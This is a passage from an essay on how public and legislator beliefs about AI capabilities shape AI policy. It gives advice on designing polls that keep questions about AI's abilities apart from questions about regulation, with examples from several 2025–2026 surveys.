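Public opinion has had limited influence on AI policy so far. Battiston and colleagues found that parties in Europe and the United States gave AI and automation little space in their platforms and on social media, although nearly two-thirds of people wanted politicians to intervene. As of 30 October 2026, the United States had still passed no federal laws on AI, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. If legislators don't act on what most voters already want,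 correcting voters' beliefs won't change policy much, though correcting legislators' beliefs might.

Very few surveys show what officials believe. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports one conducted in 2022 and 2023. Its review of earlier research says that elites, including chief executives, academics and policymakers, tend to be optimistic about AI's benefits for health care, education and efficiency. These surveys measure expectations and preferences, so they don't show whether officials judge AI's abilities any better than the public does. Anything an official learned about AI in 2023 is badly out of date. Local officials also have little say over the rules for frontier models, although they do influence where companies can build data centres.

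A bigger objection is that facts may not sway officials any more than they sway anyone else. Trump doesn't underrate AI, since he has ordered the federal government to call it "Super Intelligence". He opposes a slowdown because of China, and he could learn AI's success rates more accurately without learning how China would respond. Legislators also have to think about donors, party leaders and voters.

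The question is still worth testing. Researchers could ask legislators and their staff to guess how often a named system succeeds at tasks relevant to a bill, such as finding flaws in software or reviewing benefit claims. They could then show a random half the true rates and ask everyone for their view of the bill. Few legislators would take part, but even a small survey would show whether the people who write AI laws know what AI can do.

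### Asking and arguing more clearly

Pollsters can avoid much of this confusion by asking about ability and preference in separate questions. They could ask, "Out of 100 benefit claims, how many do you think the best AI system available today would decide correctly?" and then, "Should the government let AI decide benefit claims without a human checking?" Half the sample should get the questions in the opposite order, because people who have just said AI is good at something may feel they ought to support its use.

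*Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured support for slowing AI by averaging three ratings from 1 to 7, one about public campaigns to slow AI and two about government regulation that does so. Someone who strongly supports the campaigns but strongly opposes the regulation would average 3, while someone with no opinion on any of them would average 4. The first person would therefore appear less supportive of slowing AI than the second. Reporting the answers separately would prevent this.

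Forced-choice questions, like averages, can hide what people want. In December 2025, *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. When AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, about 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly half said the same about competing with China. Many people evidently want both, but the Fox News question made them choose one.

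Pollsters should also define their terms and give a date. Mousicos describes a survey in which 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building "superintelligent AI", defined for them as AI that outdoes people in almost every field, from science to strategy and persuasion. The voters answered at the end of September, around the time that the government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so without the definition some of them might have thought the question was about ChatGPT.

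Pollsters can also inform people before asking. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a questionnaire that explained some experts' fear that AI programs could become uncontrollable, and other experts' view that this fear is exaggerated. The answers are useful to a legislator because they show what people would want after hearing both sides. But they don't show what the public thinks without a briefing, so a pollster who wants to know both should leave a random part of the sample unbriefed.

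The same habits would improve public debate. The claim "AI can do a junior lawyer's job" is nearly impossible to check. A more useful claim would be "In tests last month, this system reviewed 100 contracts and missed a serious problem in six", which can be checked and would help a law firm or a regulator see what could go wrong. Two people who agree on that figure may still disagree, but their disagreement will be about the law, such as whether a client should be told that a machine reviewed the contract or who should pay when it misses something.
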